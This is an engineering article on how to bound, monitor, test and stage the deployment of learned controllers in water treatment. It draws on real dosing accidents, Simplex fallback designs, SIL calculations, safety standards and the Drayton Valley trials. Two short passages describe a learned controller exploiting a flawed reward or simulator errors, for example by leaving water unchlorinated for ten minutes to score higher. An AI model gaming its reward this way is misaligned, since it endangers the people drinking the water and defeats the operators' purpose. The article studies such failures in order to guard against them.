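At 1:47 pm on 7 February, a compliance officer taking samples nearby looked in, heard the pump running and unplugged it. It had run for almost 44 hours. One water sample contained 104 mg/L of fluoride, against a legal limit of 4 mg/L. The release affected 1,500 households, schools and businesses. The state counted 239 people with possible exposure, although KSL's *Report shows 239 people sickened in Utah fluoride overfeed; investigation continuing* notes that the agencies' records may include duplicates. Symptoms included vomiting and headaches.

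In both towns, maintenance work had taken a pump out of automatic control, and the remaining protections did not alert anyone who could act. A HAZOP entry for "no water, pump still running" might well have prompted Sandy to wire the fluoride pump so that it could run only with the well pump, except during brief calibration. Cooper and Wikstrom suggest much the same change. Staffing and a second instrument can also help. MWRA (2007), which supplies water elsewhere in Massachusetts, said on the day of the Spencer accident that it had duplicate acidity analysers connected to a control room staffed around the clock.

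Neither plant had a learned model, so these accidents cannot show how often an AI controller would make a dangerous choice, or whether it would have done better than the existing equipment. They also give no accident rate for conventional plants, because they are only two cases, which became known because people were hurt. They do suggest that an AI controller must be able to detect whether a pump is carrying out its commands. A pump in manual mode does not respond to its automatic controller, so an AI controller at Sandy could have sent correct commands for 44 hours without any effect.

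### Hazards that come with learning

Learned controllers add hazards of their own. None of the accidents investigated above involved such a controller, so most of these hazards are inferred from how the controllers work.

Unfamiliar raw water is the most obvious hazard. Suppose the river water in the controller's training data used up between 0.3 and 1 mg/L of chlorine, and a flood brings water that uses up 2 mg/L. A PID loop would keep adding chlorine as long as the analyser read low. A neural network has no example of such water and may do the same, do nothing or cut the dose. If the water uses up 3.5 mg/L, no controller can correct for it, because the capped pump at full speed leaves a residual of only about 0.5 mg/L. The works then has to stop taking river water. Water Research Australia warns that storms can push raw water beyond what a plant can treat.

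Drift is a slower hazard. Hypochlorite, for example, weakens in storage, which is one reason Water Research Australia wants feedback on every chlorine dose. Suppose a controller that commands the pump directly has learned that 1.25 litres an hour gives the right chlorine residual, 1 mg/L. By the end of a hot August, the solution has weakened from 120 to 100 grams per litre, and the same pump rate leaves a residual of 0.75 mg/L. The controller will correct this only if its inputs include the residual and it was trained to respond to it.

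A controller can earn a high score and still do harm if its reward omits a safety goal. Suppose the designer subtracts one point per minute for each mg/L that the chlorine residual differs from 1 mg/L. Ten minutes with no chlorine loses 10 × 1 = 10 points, while an imperceptible error of 0.01 mg/L all day loses 1,440 × 0.01 = 14.4 points. The controller therefore scores higher if it removes the tiny error but leaves the water without chlorine for ten minutes. The designer could fix this with a very large penalty for any minute below 0.6 mg/L, but a score based on the residual alone would still omit contact time, which matters if the controller can also change the flow.

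A control system that relies on a faulty sensor can miss a dangerous fault, as happened at a conventional water plant in Massachusetts. In June 2021 a customer in Oxford reported "slippery" water and a rash after showering. The water company found a pH of 10 in parts of the system and 11 in one place, compared with a normal range of 7 to 7.5. According to WaterWorld's *Mass. penalizes Aquarion Water Company for drinking water violation*, a valve malfunction had caused an overfeed of potassium hydroxide. The plant's pH probe did not detect it, so the plant neither raised an alarm nor shut down. A controller that keeps learning could make this kind of fault harder to spot. If its chlorine analyser drifts upwards over several months, the model may adapt to the false readings, and its predictions will keep matching them.

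### An operating envelope for the example works

An operating envelope is a written range of conditions and commands, based on these findings, within which the AI controller may act. The version below is for a controller that chooses the chlorine setpoint while the PLC controls the pump. The fallback controller is the PLC's ordinary loop with a fixed setpoint of 1 mg/L. The figures are illustrative, and another works would have to derive its own.

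| Subject | The AI controller may act if | Otherwise |
|---|---|---|
| Water flow | Flow is 60 to 120 m³/h | Fallback takes over; with no flow, the dosing pump stops |
| Setpoint | It is 0.8 to 1.2 mg/L and moves by at most 0.1 every 20 minutes | PLC keeps the last valid setpoint; after two minutes without a new valid one, fallback takes over |
| Pump rate | Never: the PLC sets it | PLC allows at most 3.3 L/h and 0.033 L per m³ of water |
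| Measured residual | It is 0.8 to 1.2 mg/L | Fallback takes over after five minutes; below 0.6 or above 4 mg/L, the works stops supplying water and calls an operator |
| Chlorine used up by the water | It is 0.3 to 1 mg/L, as in the training data | Fallback takes over; above 2.5 mg/L, the works stops taking river water |
| Analysers | Two analysers agree within 0.1 mg/L | PLC doses by flow alone at the last trusted dose and calls an operator |
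| Dosing pump | It is in automatic mode | AI controller stops and the PLC calls an operator |
| Model | It is the version that the operator tested | AI controller has no authority until the operator has tested the new version |

Some of these figures depend on others. The 20 minutes between setpoint changes is twice the loop's ten-minute delay, so the effect of one change shows in the readings before the controller makes the next. The limit of 2.5 mg/L on chlorine use comes from the pump cap. At 120 cubic metres an hour, the capped pump can add only 3.3 mg/L, which leaves a residual of 0.8 mg/L when chlorine use is at its limit. The analysers need a different response from the other rows because the ordinary fallback loop also relies on them. If they disagree, handing control to that loop could repeat the same error.

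A setpoint of exactly 0.8 mg/L would probably trigger the five-minute rule often, because the residual always fluctuates slightly. This would not harm the water, but it would annoy the operators, who might be tempted to switch the rule off.

Before adopting the envelope, the operator can check a year of historian data against it and count the hours that fall outside it. If the flow drops below 60 cubic metres an hour for five hours every night, the AI controller will be off for about a fifth of the year. The operator then has to decide whether the remaining hours justify the cost or to test the controller at lower flows and widen the envelope.

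## Building protections that work when the AI is wrong

A written operating envelope has no effect unless equipment enforces it. That equipment has to work even when nobody knows why the AI controller went wrong, so engineers build it from parts much simpler than the controller. They also use several layers of protection, because any one can fail.

### One bad command, layer by layer

Suppose the AI controller at the example works writes a chlorine setpoint of 10 mg/L instead of 1.0. The water uses up 0.5 mg/L, so the dose would be 10.5 mg/L, or 8.75 litres of hypochlorite solution an hour. The uncapped pump can deliver that much. With no protection, the town would get water at two and a half times the upper critical limit of 4 mg/L.

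A bound on the setpoint immediately stops the command for 10 mg/L. The PLC checks each new value against the permitted range of 0.8 to 1.2 mg/L, and if the value is outside it, keeps the last valid setpoint. This takes only a few rungs of ladder logic. But the PLC still accepts any value inside the range, including 0.8 mg/L at the start of a storm that requires 1.2 mg/L.

A rate limit slows bad changes within the range. If the setpoint can move by at most 0.1 mg/L every 20 minutes, the AI controller needs an hour to take it from 1.2 down to 0.8, which gives the other layers time to react. The rate limit also delays correct changes. The works runs at 1 mg/L, much closer to its lower critical limit of 0.6 than to its upper limit, so the operator might let the setpoint rise faster than it falls.

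Editing software can remove the limits in it. A contractor who deletes the setpoint bound by mistake may also delete the pump cap, because both are in the same program. A smaller pump, or a mechanical stop on the existing one, would limit delivery to 3.3 litres an hour whatever happens to the program. The 10 mg/L setpoint would then produce a dose just under 4 mg/L and a residual of about 3.5 mg/L. A physical limit would not prevent underdosing, so it would not help if the AI controller wrote a setpoint of 0.1 mg/L.

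An interlock blocks one dangerous combination of conditions. At the works, the dosing pump's power could run through a flow switch, so that the pump runs only while water is moving. This wouldn't affect a 10 mg/L setpoint at normal flow, but it would prevent strong solution from collecting in a still pipe. The faulty flow switch at Sandy shows why interlocks need regular testing.

A safety instrumented system is a separate protection with its own sensor, logic and means of shutting equipment down. The works could fit another analyser, a small safety controller, and relays that cut power to the dosing and supply pumps when the residual goes below 0.6 or above 4 mg/L. None of these would be connected to the AI controller. If a setpoint of 0.1 gets through, the dose falls to 0.6 mg/L, and the system stops the supply when the underdosed water reaches its analyser about ten minutes later. Water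 takes 30 minutes to reach the first house, so staff can still flush the pipe before anyone drinks from it.

The last layer is a monitor that hands control to the fallback controller, for example when valid setpoints stop arriving. Unlike a limit on commands, it can also take into account where the plant is heading. This matters because a plant with delays can reach an unsafe state through a series of permitted commands. The international technical report ISO/IEC TR 5469, which the Bureau of Indian Standards adopted unchanged as *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024), warns that limiting outputs is usually unsuitable where the process responds slowly. Very tight limits also leave the AI merely imitating the limiter.

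### When to hand over to the fallback

Engineers call this arrangement of monitor and fallback the Simplex architecture, or more generally run-time assurance. According to *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025), its inventors wanted a safe way to try out new, complex controllers on safety-critical systems. *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025), which concerns mobile robots, requires the fallback controller and the monitor to keep the system safe, but requires no guarantees from the high-performance controller. An assessor of the example works can therefore concentrate on the PLC loop and the monitor, without proving anything about a neural network.

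A monitor that hands control from the AI to a fallback controller protects the plant only if it switches while the fallback can still keep the plant inside its limits, allowing for every delay in the handover. Waiting until the plant reaches a limit is too late. *Safe Reinforcement Learning Control for Water Distribution Networks* (Ledesma, 2022) describes a state that is still inside the limits but from which every possible action leads outside them.

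Suppose the AI controller commands the dosing pump directly, and a storm makes the water use up an extra 0.02 mg/L of chlorine every minute. The controller fails to respond and leaves the dose at 1.5 mg/L. The monitor needs one minute to detect this and switch to the fallback, but ten minutes' worth of underdosed water is already in the pipe between the pump and the analyser, and the fallback cannot change the dose in that water.

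switching level = lower limit + fastest fall × total delay

0.6 + 0.02 × (1 + 10) = 0.82 mg/L

If the monitor acts when the analyser reads 0.82 mg/L, the lowest residual in the water will be exactly 0.6 mg/L. The fallback then has to raise the dose at once, say to 2 mg/L, because the analyser will not show the full shortage for another ten minutes. If the analyser may read 0.05 mg/L too high, the switching level rises to 0.87 mg/L.

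The operating envelope for the works allows the residual to stay below 0.8 mg/L for five minutes before the fallback takes over. That is reasonable when the AI controller only chooses setpoints, because the PLC keeps correcting the dose. If the AI controller ran the pumps directly in this storm, the residual would fall to 0.7 mg/L during those five minutes and to 0.5 mg/L during the next ten. An operator who gives the AI controller more authority therefore has to recalculate the switching rule.

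If a faster storm can lower the residual by 0.04 mg/L a minute, the switching level becomes 1.04 mg/L, which is above the target and leaves the AI controller no room to operate. Moving the analyser closer to the pump to cut the delay from ten minutes to five brings the level back to 0.84 mg/L. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues, 2026) describes the same restriction in robots, where the high-performance controller can operate only in conditions from which the fallback provably recovers. The paper proposes choosing between several fallbacks to widen that range of conditions.

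More complicated plants need a computer to do this calculation. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) describes real-time reachability analysis, in which software calculates which states the plant could reach next and uses the result to decide whether to switch. This works better than a fixed threshold when several tanks and pumps interact, provided the model of the plant is accurate.

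Ledesma tested a related design on a laboratory water network with real pumps and an elevated tank. A supervisor predicted the tank level one step ahead and overruled the learning controller if the prediction, including its uncertainty, crossed a limit. For the first three hours the predictions were poor and the supervisor intervened often. The learned policy settled after about eight hours. The design assumes that the pump can always correct the level within one step. That assumption would fail at the chlorine works if the steps were shorter than the ten-minute delay.

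The operator also needs a rule for returning control to the AI. If the AI regains control as soon as the residual rises above 0.82 mg/L, it may repeat the mistake and lose control again every few minutes. The works could require an hour of stable readings, or an operator's approval, before switching back.

### Stopping, holding or falling back

A waterworks cannot always respond to a fault by safely switching everything off, as many factories can. When pipes lose pressure, contaminated groundwater can enter through leaks, and hydrants may run dry. Yang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Learning-Augmented Online Control for Decarbonizing Water Infrastructures*, give the example of a conference centre whose controller lets the water tank run low before a fire.

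How long the works can stop depends on storage. Suppose the town has an 800 cubic metre tank and keeps 200 of that for fires. At an average demand of 100 cubic metres an hour, a full tank would reach the fire reserve in six hours, or in three if demand doubled in the morning. Stopping the supply therefore gives someone time to reach the works, but the fault still has to be fixed before then.

Holding the last value avoids the interruption, but the effect depends on which value the PLC holds. If it holds the setpoint, the loop keeps correcting the dose. If it holds the dose because the analysers disagree, the dose no longer adjusts to changes in the water. If water during a storm uses up an extra 0.02 mg/L every minute, the residual drops from 1.0 to 0.6 mg/L in 20 minutes. If the PLC holds the pump rate instead, even a change in flow alters the dose.

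Falling back to the PLC loop is normally the best response to a fault in the AI controller itself. It keeps water flowing and the residual under control, but it doesn't help if the fault is in the analyser. Official guidance advises setting thresholds for this fallback.

| Response | When to use it at the example works | Main danger |
|---|---|---|
| Fall back to the PLC loop | The AI controller fails or leaves its limits, and the analysers agree | The loop trusts a faulty analyser |
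| Hold the last trusted dose | The analysers disagree | A fast storm brings the residual down to 0.6 mg/L in 20 minutes |
| Stop supply and dosing together | The residual passes a critical limit, or nobody has restored a trusted reading within 20 minutes | The tank reaches its fire reserve after about six hours |

Water supply and chlorine dosing have to stop together, because stopping only the chlorine pump would send untreated water into the town. Other systems need to rank their fallback actions differently. Stopping a drainage pump during heavy rain may flood the land it protects, but closing an irrigation valve for an hour rarely hurts a crop.

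### How often the layers fail together

The probability of failure on demand is the chance that a protection does not work when it is needed. IEC 61508, the general international standard for functional safety, groups these probabilities into four safety integrity levels (SILs).

| Level | Probability of failure on demand | In other words |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 0.01 to 0.1 | Fails between 1 time in 100 and 1 in 10 |
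| SIL 2 | 0.001 to 0.01 | Fails between 1 time in 1,000 and 1 in 100 |
| SIL 3 | 0.0001 to 0.001 | Fails between 1 time in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000 |
| SIL 4 | 0.00001 to 0.0001 | Fails between 1 time in 100,000 and 1 in 10,000 |

These figures apply to protections that a plant needs no more than about once a year. For protections needed more often, the standard uses the number of dangerous failures per hour instead.

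Frequent testing makes a protection much less likely to fail when it is needed. Suppose a shut-off relay sticks once in 50 years on average, and only a test reveals it. With a yearly test, a stuck relay stays stuck for half a year on average, so the probability of failure on demand is 1/50 × 1/2 = 0.01. Testing every three months reduces it to 0.0025. If nobody tests the relay for ten years, it rises to about 0.1.

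To see how layers combine, suppose the AI controller gives two unsafe dose commands a year. The PLC's limits fail to stop 1 in 10 of them, and the separate safety system fails 1 time in 100:

2 × 1/10 × 1/100 = 0.002 harmful events a year

That is one event in 500 years, provided the two layers fail independently. Now suppose they both rely on the same chlorine analyser, which fails 1 time in 50, and that the earlier figures left the analyser out. When it fails, neither layer works. When it works, the earlier figures still apply:

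2 × (1/50 + 49/50 × 1/10 × 1/100) ≈ 0.042 harmful events a year

This is about one event in 24 years, some 20 times the rate in the first answer. The shared analyser accounts for nearly all of it. If the works buys a safety system ten times as reliable, the rate drops only to 0.040 events a year. If it gives each layer its own analyser of the same quality, the rate drops to about 0.007, or one event in 140 years.

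Even then, the two analysers have to fail for different reasons. If they draw water through the same sample pipe, one blockage can disable both. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026), on autonomous systems, notes that ordinary redundancy also remains vulnerable to the correlated and design-level faults common in learned components. Two neural networks trained on the same historian data may both misjudge the same flood, so a second network is a poor choice for the monitor unless the operator can show that it is independent.

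The least certain number in the calculation is the rate of two unsafe commands a year, which is an assumption. All the results are proportional to it, so a controller that gives twenty a year would have ten times as many harmful events. Unlike a relay, which wears out at random, a neural network may repeat the same error every time the same kind of storm arrives, so the unsafe commands may also come in clusters.

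### Safety built into the learner

Developers can also try to prevent the AI controller from giving unsafe commands. The simplest method is constrained learning, which penalises the controller for breaking a limit and raises the penalty until violations become rare enough. *Survey and Tutorial of Reinforcement Learning Methods in Process Systems Engineering* (2025) distinguishes statistical safety, where a controller respects its limits on average, from hard safety, where it respects them at every step. Process plants typically need hard safety, but standard constrained learning mainly provides statistical safety.

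*Learning When to Act* (2026) compared two safeguards on standard control problems outside the water industry. One overrode the controller whenever it predicted a violation, so by construction none occurred. The other only penalised predicted violations, and violations occurred 8% of the time on a pendulum and 35% of the time on a small drone. Both rates rose as training continued.

A shield is a stricter method. Before training, software uses a model of the plant to compute which actions are safe in each state, and the learner can choose only among those. *Learning Safe and Optimal Control Strategies for Storm Water Detention Ponds* (2021) did this by treating pond control as a game against the weather. The software first computed a strategy that was safe without relying on the odds of rain, and reinforcement learning then looked for the best strategy within those limits. Shields can become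 very large, and *Uppaal Coshy* (2025) presents a tool for making them compact, which should make them easier to inspect.

A control barrier function does a similar job with a formula. It measures how far the plant is from danger and limits how fast that distance may shrink. At the chlorine works, the distance could be h = residual − 0.6, and the rule could be that the residual may fall by at most 0.05 × h each minute. The permitted fall would then be 0.02 mg/L a minute at a residual of 1 mg/L, and 0.005 mg/L a minute at 0.7 mg/L. Because of the ten-minute delay, the works would have to apply the rule to a predicted residual, so the protection would depend on how accurate the prediction was.

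Both methods depend heavily on a model of the plant. *Safe Greenhouse Climate Control Using Lagrangian-Constrained PPO with Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks* (2026) uses penalties instead for this reason. Yin, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable Model-Free Safety Filters via Reinforcement Learning*, try to avoid the problem by learning a safety filter, which passes safe commands unchanged and alters unsafe ones as little as possible. Training the filter doesn't require deriving its limits from a model. However, their mathematical proof of safety applies to linear systems and still requires a model of the plant.

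Yang and colleagues compared several methods by simulating rooftop water tanks on 20 buildings over a year. Their own method limits the learned controller at each step so that its accumulated risk stays within a chosen margin of a conventional controller's. The risk score combines deviation from the proper tank level with the load on the electricity supply, and a lower score is safer. The last column shows results with random noise added to the demand.

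| Controller | Average energy cost | Worst risk score, usual demand | Worst risk score, unfamiliar demand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional | $7,344 | 2.04 | 4.09 |
| Learned, without safety limits | $6,169 | 6.17 | 11.00 |
| Learned, with a limit on average risk | $6,584 | 4.60 | 7.68 |
| Learned, within 40% of conventional risk | $6,872 | 2.76 | 4.36 |

The stepwise limit removed most of the extra risk and more than half of the energy saving. But its guarantee is relative to the conventional controller's risk, which doubled on unfamiliar demand, so the risk that the method permits doubled too.

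In *Neuro-Symbolic Pump Scheduling for Safe and Cost-efficient Water Distribution Networks*, Islam, Yao and colleagues placed a rule-based supervisor over a learned pump controller on a simulated network for a small city. Over one simulated week, tank levels stayed within their limits 85% of the time, compared with 76% without the supervisor, but pumping cost more. In one tank, the supervisor reduced the time within limits from 98% to 83% because the pump rules were based only on a neighbouring tank. These results fall well short of a guarantee that levels will stay within limits, since an override can prevent only the problems that its rules cover and the pumps can physically correct.

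Other simulations are more encouraging. *Reinforcement Learning for Dynamic Pump Scheduling under Demand Uncertainty* (Zanutto, 2025) reports a learned scheduler that kept pressure within bounds even in scenarios absent from its training. But an operator may not need learning at all. *A Robust Predictive Control Method for Pump Scheduling in Water Distribution Networks* (Ürkmez, 2025) applies a conventional predictive method to a model of the network in Randers, Denmark. The method met the constraints better than two standard versions, with comparable costs.

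None of these results comes from AI in live control of a public water supply. Building safety into the learning controller is still useful if it makes unsafe commands rarer, because the works then relies on its other protections less often. Halving the two unsafe commands a year would halve the 0.042 harmful events a year. But built-in safety cannot replace a separate safety system, because a well-trained controller with a faulty analyser will still choose the wrong dose.

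### How the safety standards treat AI

IEC 61508 sets out how to develop and test the electronic systems that carry out safety functions. Its preferred order is to design the danger out, then add protective devices, then inform users. Choosing a dosing pump that cannot deliver a dangerous dose designs the danger out, and the separate shutdown system is a protective device.

Under the standard, developers should write a specification and build software to meet it, but a learned model gets its behaviour from data. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), the original edition of TR 5469, says that mature functional-safety standards do not cover AI and that some explicitly forbid it. The report describes possible approaches but does not impose requirements.

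TR 5469 classifies AI partly by its connection to the safety function. Level A covers AI inside the safety system, such as a learned model that decides when to shut off the chlorine. Level B covers AI that engineers use only while developing that system. Level C covers AI that is outside the safety function but can affect it, for example by changing how often the plant needs that function. Level D covers AI that cannot affect the safety function because it is kept separate and its behaviour is controlled. The AI controller at the example works fits level C, because its bad setpoints require the safety system to act.

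A second scale describes how well developers can verify the technology. Class I technology can follow existing standards, class II needs additional methods, and class III has no known set of methods that reduces the risk enough. According to the Bureau of Indian Standards edition, deep-learning models are more likely to be in class II or III. Class III technology is suitable only for level D. A controller that keeps learning in service is also limited to level D, because the other levels permit only training done beforehand. An operator who wants continual learning therefore has to show that the AI cannot affect the safety function, which is difficult if the AI writes the chlorine setpoint.

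ISO/IEC is developing a three-part technical specification on the same subject, TS 22440. It registered Part 1, *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Part 1*, as a project in May 2024. *Artificial intelligence*, a listing by the German standards body DIN, describes Part 1 as a set of requirements, including some for non-AI protections around an AI system. *New Work Item Proposal*, from the British standards body BSI, describes Part 2 as guidance. Part 3, *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Part 3*, contains examples of application, and the comment period on its committee draft closed on 11 April 2026.

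A committee draft can still change, so a utility should check what ISO/IEC has published before naming TS 22440 in a contract. The utility can already ask a supplier which TR 5469 level and class the product belongs to, and what evidence supports the answer.

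## Testing the AI and giving it control in stages

Protections limit the harm from a bad command, but the operator also needs to know how often the AI controller gives one. Reading a neural network's weights won't show this, so someone has to test the controller. Running it on the town's water is the most realistic test but also the most dangerous. A sensible approach is to start with tests that cannot affect the water and give the controller more authority as it passes them.

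The table shows eight stages as they might look at the example works. The conditions for moving on are illustrative.

| Stage | Faults it can reveal | Faults it cannot reveal | Condition for moving on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replay of past data | Crashes, absurd outputs, poor handling of missing readings | Harmful effects of the AI's own commands | A year of data with no output outside 0.8 to 1.2 mg/L |
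| Simulator | Hunting, late reactions, a badly designed reward | Anything the simulator gets wrong or omits | Residual stays above 0.6 mg/L in every simulated storm |
| Hardware in the loop | Wrong units, lost messages, errors in the PLC's limits | Dirty sensors, unexpected water chemistry | PLC blocks every bad setpoint and takes over within two minutes if the AI goes silent |
| Pilot plant | Poor response to real water and ageing equipment | Problems with full-size delays, rare events | Three months that include heavy rain |
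| Shadow mode | Problems with live data, disagreements with operators | Harmful effects of the AI's own commands | Three months, with every large disagreement explained |
| Advice | Recommendations that operators misread or accept too easily | What happens when nobody filters the commands | Operators reject bad advice planted as a test |
| Bounded setpoints | Bad responses of the real plant to the AI's commands | Faults outside the bounds | A year with no unsafe setpoint and a measured benefit |
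| Wider control | Faults over a larger range of flows and doses | Rare combinations of events | None: monitoring continues |

A small works can leave out the pilot plant if its supplier has already run one on similar water.

### Why past data cannot test new commands

In a replay, the AI controller reads old measurements from the historian in order, and software records what it would have done. The measurements do not change in response to the controller's proposals. For example, the badly tuned controller adds 0.3 mg/L of chlorine every minute during a ten-minute delay. In a replay, it proposes adding 0.3 mg/L to the dose the plant actually used, so no proposal is more than 0.3 mg/L too high. On the real plant, the ten additions would accumulate and the dose would reach 4.5 mg/L.

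Training a model on the same records does not fully solve this. The works gave its highest chlorine doses during storms, when dirty water was using the chlorine up, so high doses often appear in the records alongside low residuals. A model trained on them could predict that adding chlorine lowers the residual. *Data-Driven Open-Loop Simulation for Digital-Twin Operator Decision Support in Wastewater Treatment* (2026) describes a model trained on one plant's records and warns that the model's answers to what-if questions are learned associations, not causal guarantees. The paper therefore recommends using the model to screen scenarios, with an operator reviewing the results.

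Yunus, Jalla and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement-Learning-Enabled Supervisory Control of a Full-Scale Anaerobic Digestion Facility*, measured how much uncertainty this leaves. They studied a large sewage works in the southeastern US, where microbes in heated tanks turn sludge into biogas. Their AI chose how much sludge and food waste to feed the tanks each day. They trained it on a digital twin, a simulation of the plant, then used the twin and a year of real plant records to estimate how much gas the AI's choices would have produced.

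The estimate was 39% above the plant's actual production. Nearly all of the difference was error in the simulation, which overestimated the results of the operators' own choices by about as much. After the researchers corrected for this, the AI's gain shrank to 2.7%, with a 52.4% chance that there was any gain. The same calculation gave a 53.5% chance of a gain when the operators' past commands were compared with themselves. The comparison also used the recorded acidity regardless of what the AI fed to the tanks, so it could not show whether the AI would have upset the microbes.

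### Simulators, test benches and pilot plants

A simulator does respond to commands, so it would quickly expose the hunting controller, and a controller can fail in a hundred simulated storms without hurting anyone. But a controller trained in a simulator also learns the simulator's errors.

*Model-Based Reinforcement Learning for Chemical Dosing Optimization* (2026) shows how little data a simulator can be built on. Its virtual sewage works is a neural network trained on records from a real plant in northern China. The dataset has 227 records, about one a day from January to mid-August. In this simulator, the learned controllers scored about 70, compared with 61 for the proportional control in use at the plant, and the two best ones settled on low chemical doses. Those doses may be a real saving, or they may come from an error in the virtual plant that makes low doses look harmless, which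 a learner rewarded for saving chemicals will tend to exploit. Daily records can't show what happens within an hour, and these include no autumn data. The paper calls for pilot-scale validation.

In the TU Delft master's thesis *Artificial Intelligence for Optimising Water Management and Control in Critical Infrastructures*, Sacile (2025) trained two controllers for the air supply at sewage works. The controllers used less energy than the baseline control and kept oxygen levels stable under disturbances based on real energy prices and inflows. Sacile concludes that the approach is feasible for real-world use. However, Sacile trained the controllers on a linear model, in which doubling a change in the air supply doubles its effect, and real tanks do not respond in such exact proportion. The results therefore justify a pilot but do not show that the controllers would operate safely.

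*The Challenges of Using Reinforcement Learning for Controlling Industrial Energy Systems* (Lademann, Vincent and colleagues, 2026) describes a test outside the water industry, in which a learned controller ran a real heating network at a research factory. Engineers had calibrated the simulator with measurements, and its energy totals over two days were within about 6% of the real ones. The controller ran stably on the real network but performed significantly worse than in simulation.

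Simulators learned from data can also go wrong quickly. In *Dynamics Models for Offline Hyperparameter Selection in Real-World RL*, Coblin, Wang and colleagues (2026) built several from sensor data collected at a pilot waterworks. The neural networks' predictions tended to collapse after 50 to 100 time steps. A simpler method, which looks up similar moments in the records and copies what happened next, produced realistic membrane pressures for 30,000 steps but did less well on other sensors. Operators offered a simulator should ask how long its predictions stay close to plant data that wasn't used to build it.

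Hardware-in-the-loop testing connects the real PLC to a simulated plant. It catches mistakes that have little to do with learning, such as a mismatch in units. The AI controller might send 95 to mean 0.95 mg/L, while the PLC reads it as 95 mg/L. The test shows whether the PLC's limits reject the value and whether the alarm reaches anyone. Ledesma describes a laboratory network at Aalborg University that goes further by reproducing water systems at small scale, with local PLCs and a SCADA computer, so researchers can rehearse leaks, contamination and supply interruptions.

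A pilot plant adds real river water and real membranes or filters to the test. But its pipes are shorter than those in the full-size plant, so a controller tuned to a one-minute delay in the pilot may oscillate when the delay is ten minutes. A three-month trial may also end without testing the controller in a flood.

### From shadow mode to the first real commands

In shadow mode the AI controller receives live data and proposes setpoints, but the plant keeps following the PLC. The controller has to handle interruptions that someone may have removed from the historian data, such as a radio link that drops for ten minutes or an analyser that is offline for cleaning. Like replay, shadow mode shows little about how the plant would respond to the controller's setpoints, so the hunting controller could still pass.

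The disagreements between the operator and the AI are the most useful output. Suppose the operator raises the setpoint to 1.2 mg/L before a storm and the AI proposes 0.8 mg/L. The operator may have seen a forecast that the AI does not receive, or may be overcautious, and someone has to find out which. Ganesh Rao, chief executive of the supplier RLCore, gives a similar example in WaterWorld's *RLCore launches reinforcement learning tool for water system optimization*, where an operator knows that a football game will raise the load on the plant but the software lacks that information.

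For the advice stage, *Reinforcement learning-based DSS for coagulant and disinfectant dosage selection* (Álvarez Díez, Pena Rois and colleagues, 2024) describes a tool developed on a replica of a drinking-water plant, then given to a real plant for comments from experienced staff. Results from this stage tend to make the AI look better than it is, because operators carry out the good advice and reject some of the bad. Planting an occasional bad recommendation, such as a setpoint of 0.5 mg/L, is a better test of the operators. If they accept it, the PLC will still block it, but the works is not ready for the next stage.

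Once the AI controller can choose setpoints within bounds, its commands affect the readings it later receives. The works could begin with a range of 0.95 to 1.05 mg/L on weekdays, when staff are present, and widen it in steps to 0.8 to 1.2 mg/L. To measure the benefit, the works could alternate weekly between AI control and the fixed setpoint of 1 mg/L. Comparing this year with last year is less reliable, because the river may have been cleaner this year.

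### What operators and researchers have tried

Drayton Valley, a town of about 8,000 people in Alberta, Canada, has been through several of these stages. The University of Alberta's *AI pilot project aims to make water treatment greener, more efficient* (October 2020) announced that a small pilot plant was running inside the town's waterworks. Researchers could experiment there with chemical doses and membrane cleaning because all the water the pilot plant treated went to the sewer, according to *ISL Adapt* (2021) from Amii, an Alberta AI institute.

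Much of the published research from Drayton Valley concerns prediction. *GVFs in the Real World* (2023) describes plant data as noisy and often incomplete. Coblin and colleagues discarded any of the pilot's 480 sensor channels that had constant values or consistently missing data. Their software predicted readings but did not act on the plant. Amii reports that another team had built a simulator from the main plant's data by October 2023.

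By June 2025 a learned controller was adjusting chemicals and filter washing at the main plant. Hemmadi (2025), in *The very boring ways AI is actually changing the world*, reports that the controller ran on servers at the site and could make changes only within a range set by operators. AI was therefore in live control of a public water supply, at the bounded-setpoint stage. RLCore, which Martha White, one of the pilot's researchers, co-founded in 2024, supplies the controller.

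RLCore's *Drayton Valley Coagulant Dosing Agent* covers control of coagulant, a chemical that makes fine particles clump together so membranes can catch them. RLCore's *Drayton Valley Backwash Agent* covers washing those membranes. RLCore also reports a controller at the utility EPCOR for scrubbers, which normally clean foul air. Ziang Zhu and colleagues at Nanjing University published a peer-reviewed experiment with real laboratory reactors. *The AI That Learned to Clean Sewage (And Actually Explain Itself)* (2026) summarises the experiment for general readers.

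| Trial | What the AI controls | Duration or comparison | Reported result | Who reported it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drayton Valley, coagulant | Dose setpoints within operators' limits | 2025, against operators' dosing | 13% lower chemical cost; response time cut from 12 hours to 1 | RLCore, the supplier |
| Drayton Valley, membranes | Flow and length of each wash | Ten months, against another set of membranes | Permeability up 25% | RLCore, the supplier |
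| EPCOR, scrubbers | Scrubber operation | Under 12 months | 47% less chemical | RLCore, the supplier |
| Nanjing, laboratory reactors | Oxygen and recirculation, directly | Short disturbances, against rule-based control | Nitrogen exceedance down about 30%; cost down 36.5% | The researchers, at second hand |

RLCore, the supplier, describes the faster response as a 95% improvement, but going from 12 hours to one is a 92% cut. In the membrane trial, another AI controller ran the comparison membranes until September, so the 25% is not purely a gain over conventional control. *AI Optimizes Drayton Valley’s Water Operations*, from Alberta Municipalities, the association of the province's towns, repeats the 13% and adds a 15% cut in wasted wash water, but gives no method.

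All these figures measure savings or performance, not the rate of unsafe commands. Dosing coagulant is a reasonable first task for a learned controller, because a bad dose will often clog the membranes or waste chemicals before it harms anyone. For the same reason, success with coagulant is weak evidence that the controller can dose chlorine safely.

Amii's *From Research to Reality* reports that RLCore's system was active at three water and wastewater sites. According to RLCore's launch announcement, its newer product, RLTune, lets operators increase the system's autonomy as their trust in it grows. Meeting a written test condition is a better reason to give the system more authority than operators' trust, which may grow simply because nothing has gone wrong yet. In the same announcement, RLCore claims improvements of 15 to 25% in chemical and energy use at live sites. But Rao told WaterWorld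 that the 15 or 20% energy saving expected for one new customer came from simulation, that plant data would follow within two months, and that even 5% would please the company.

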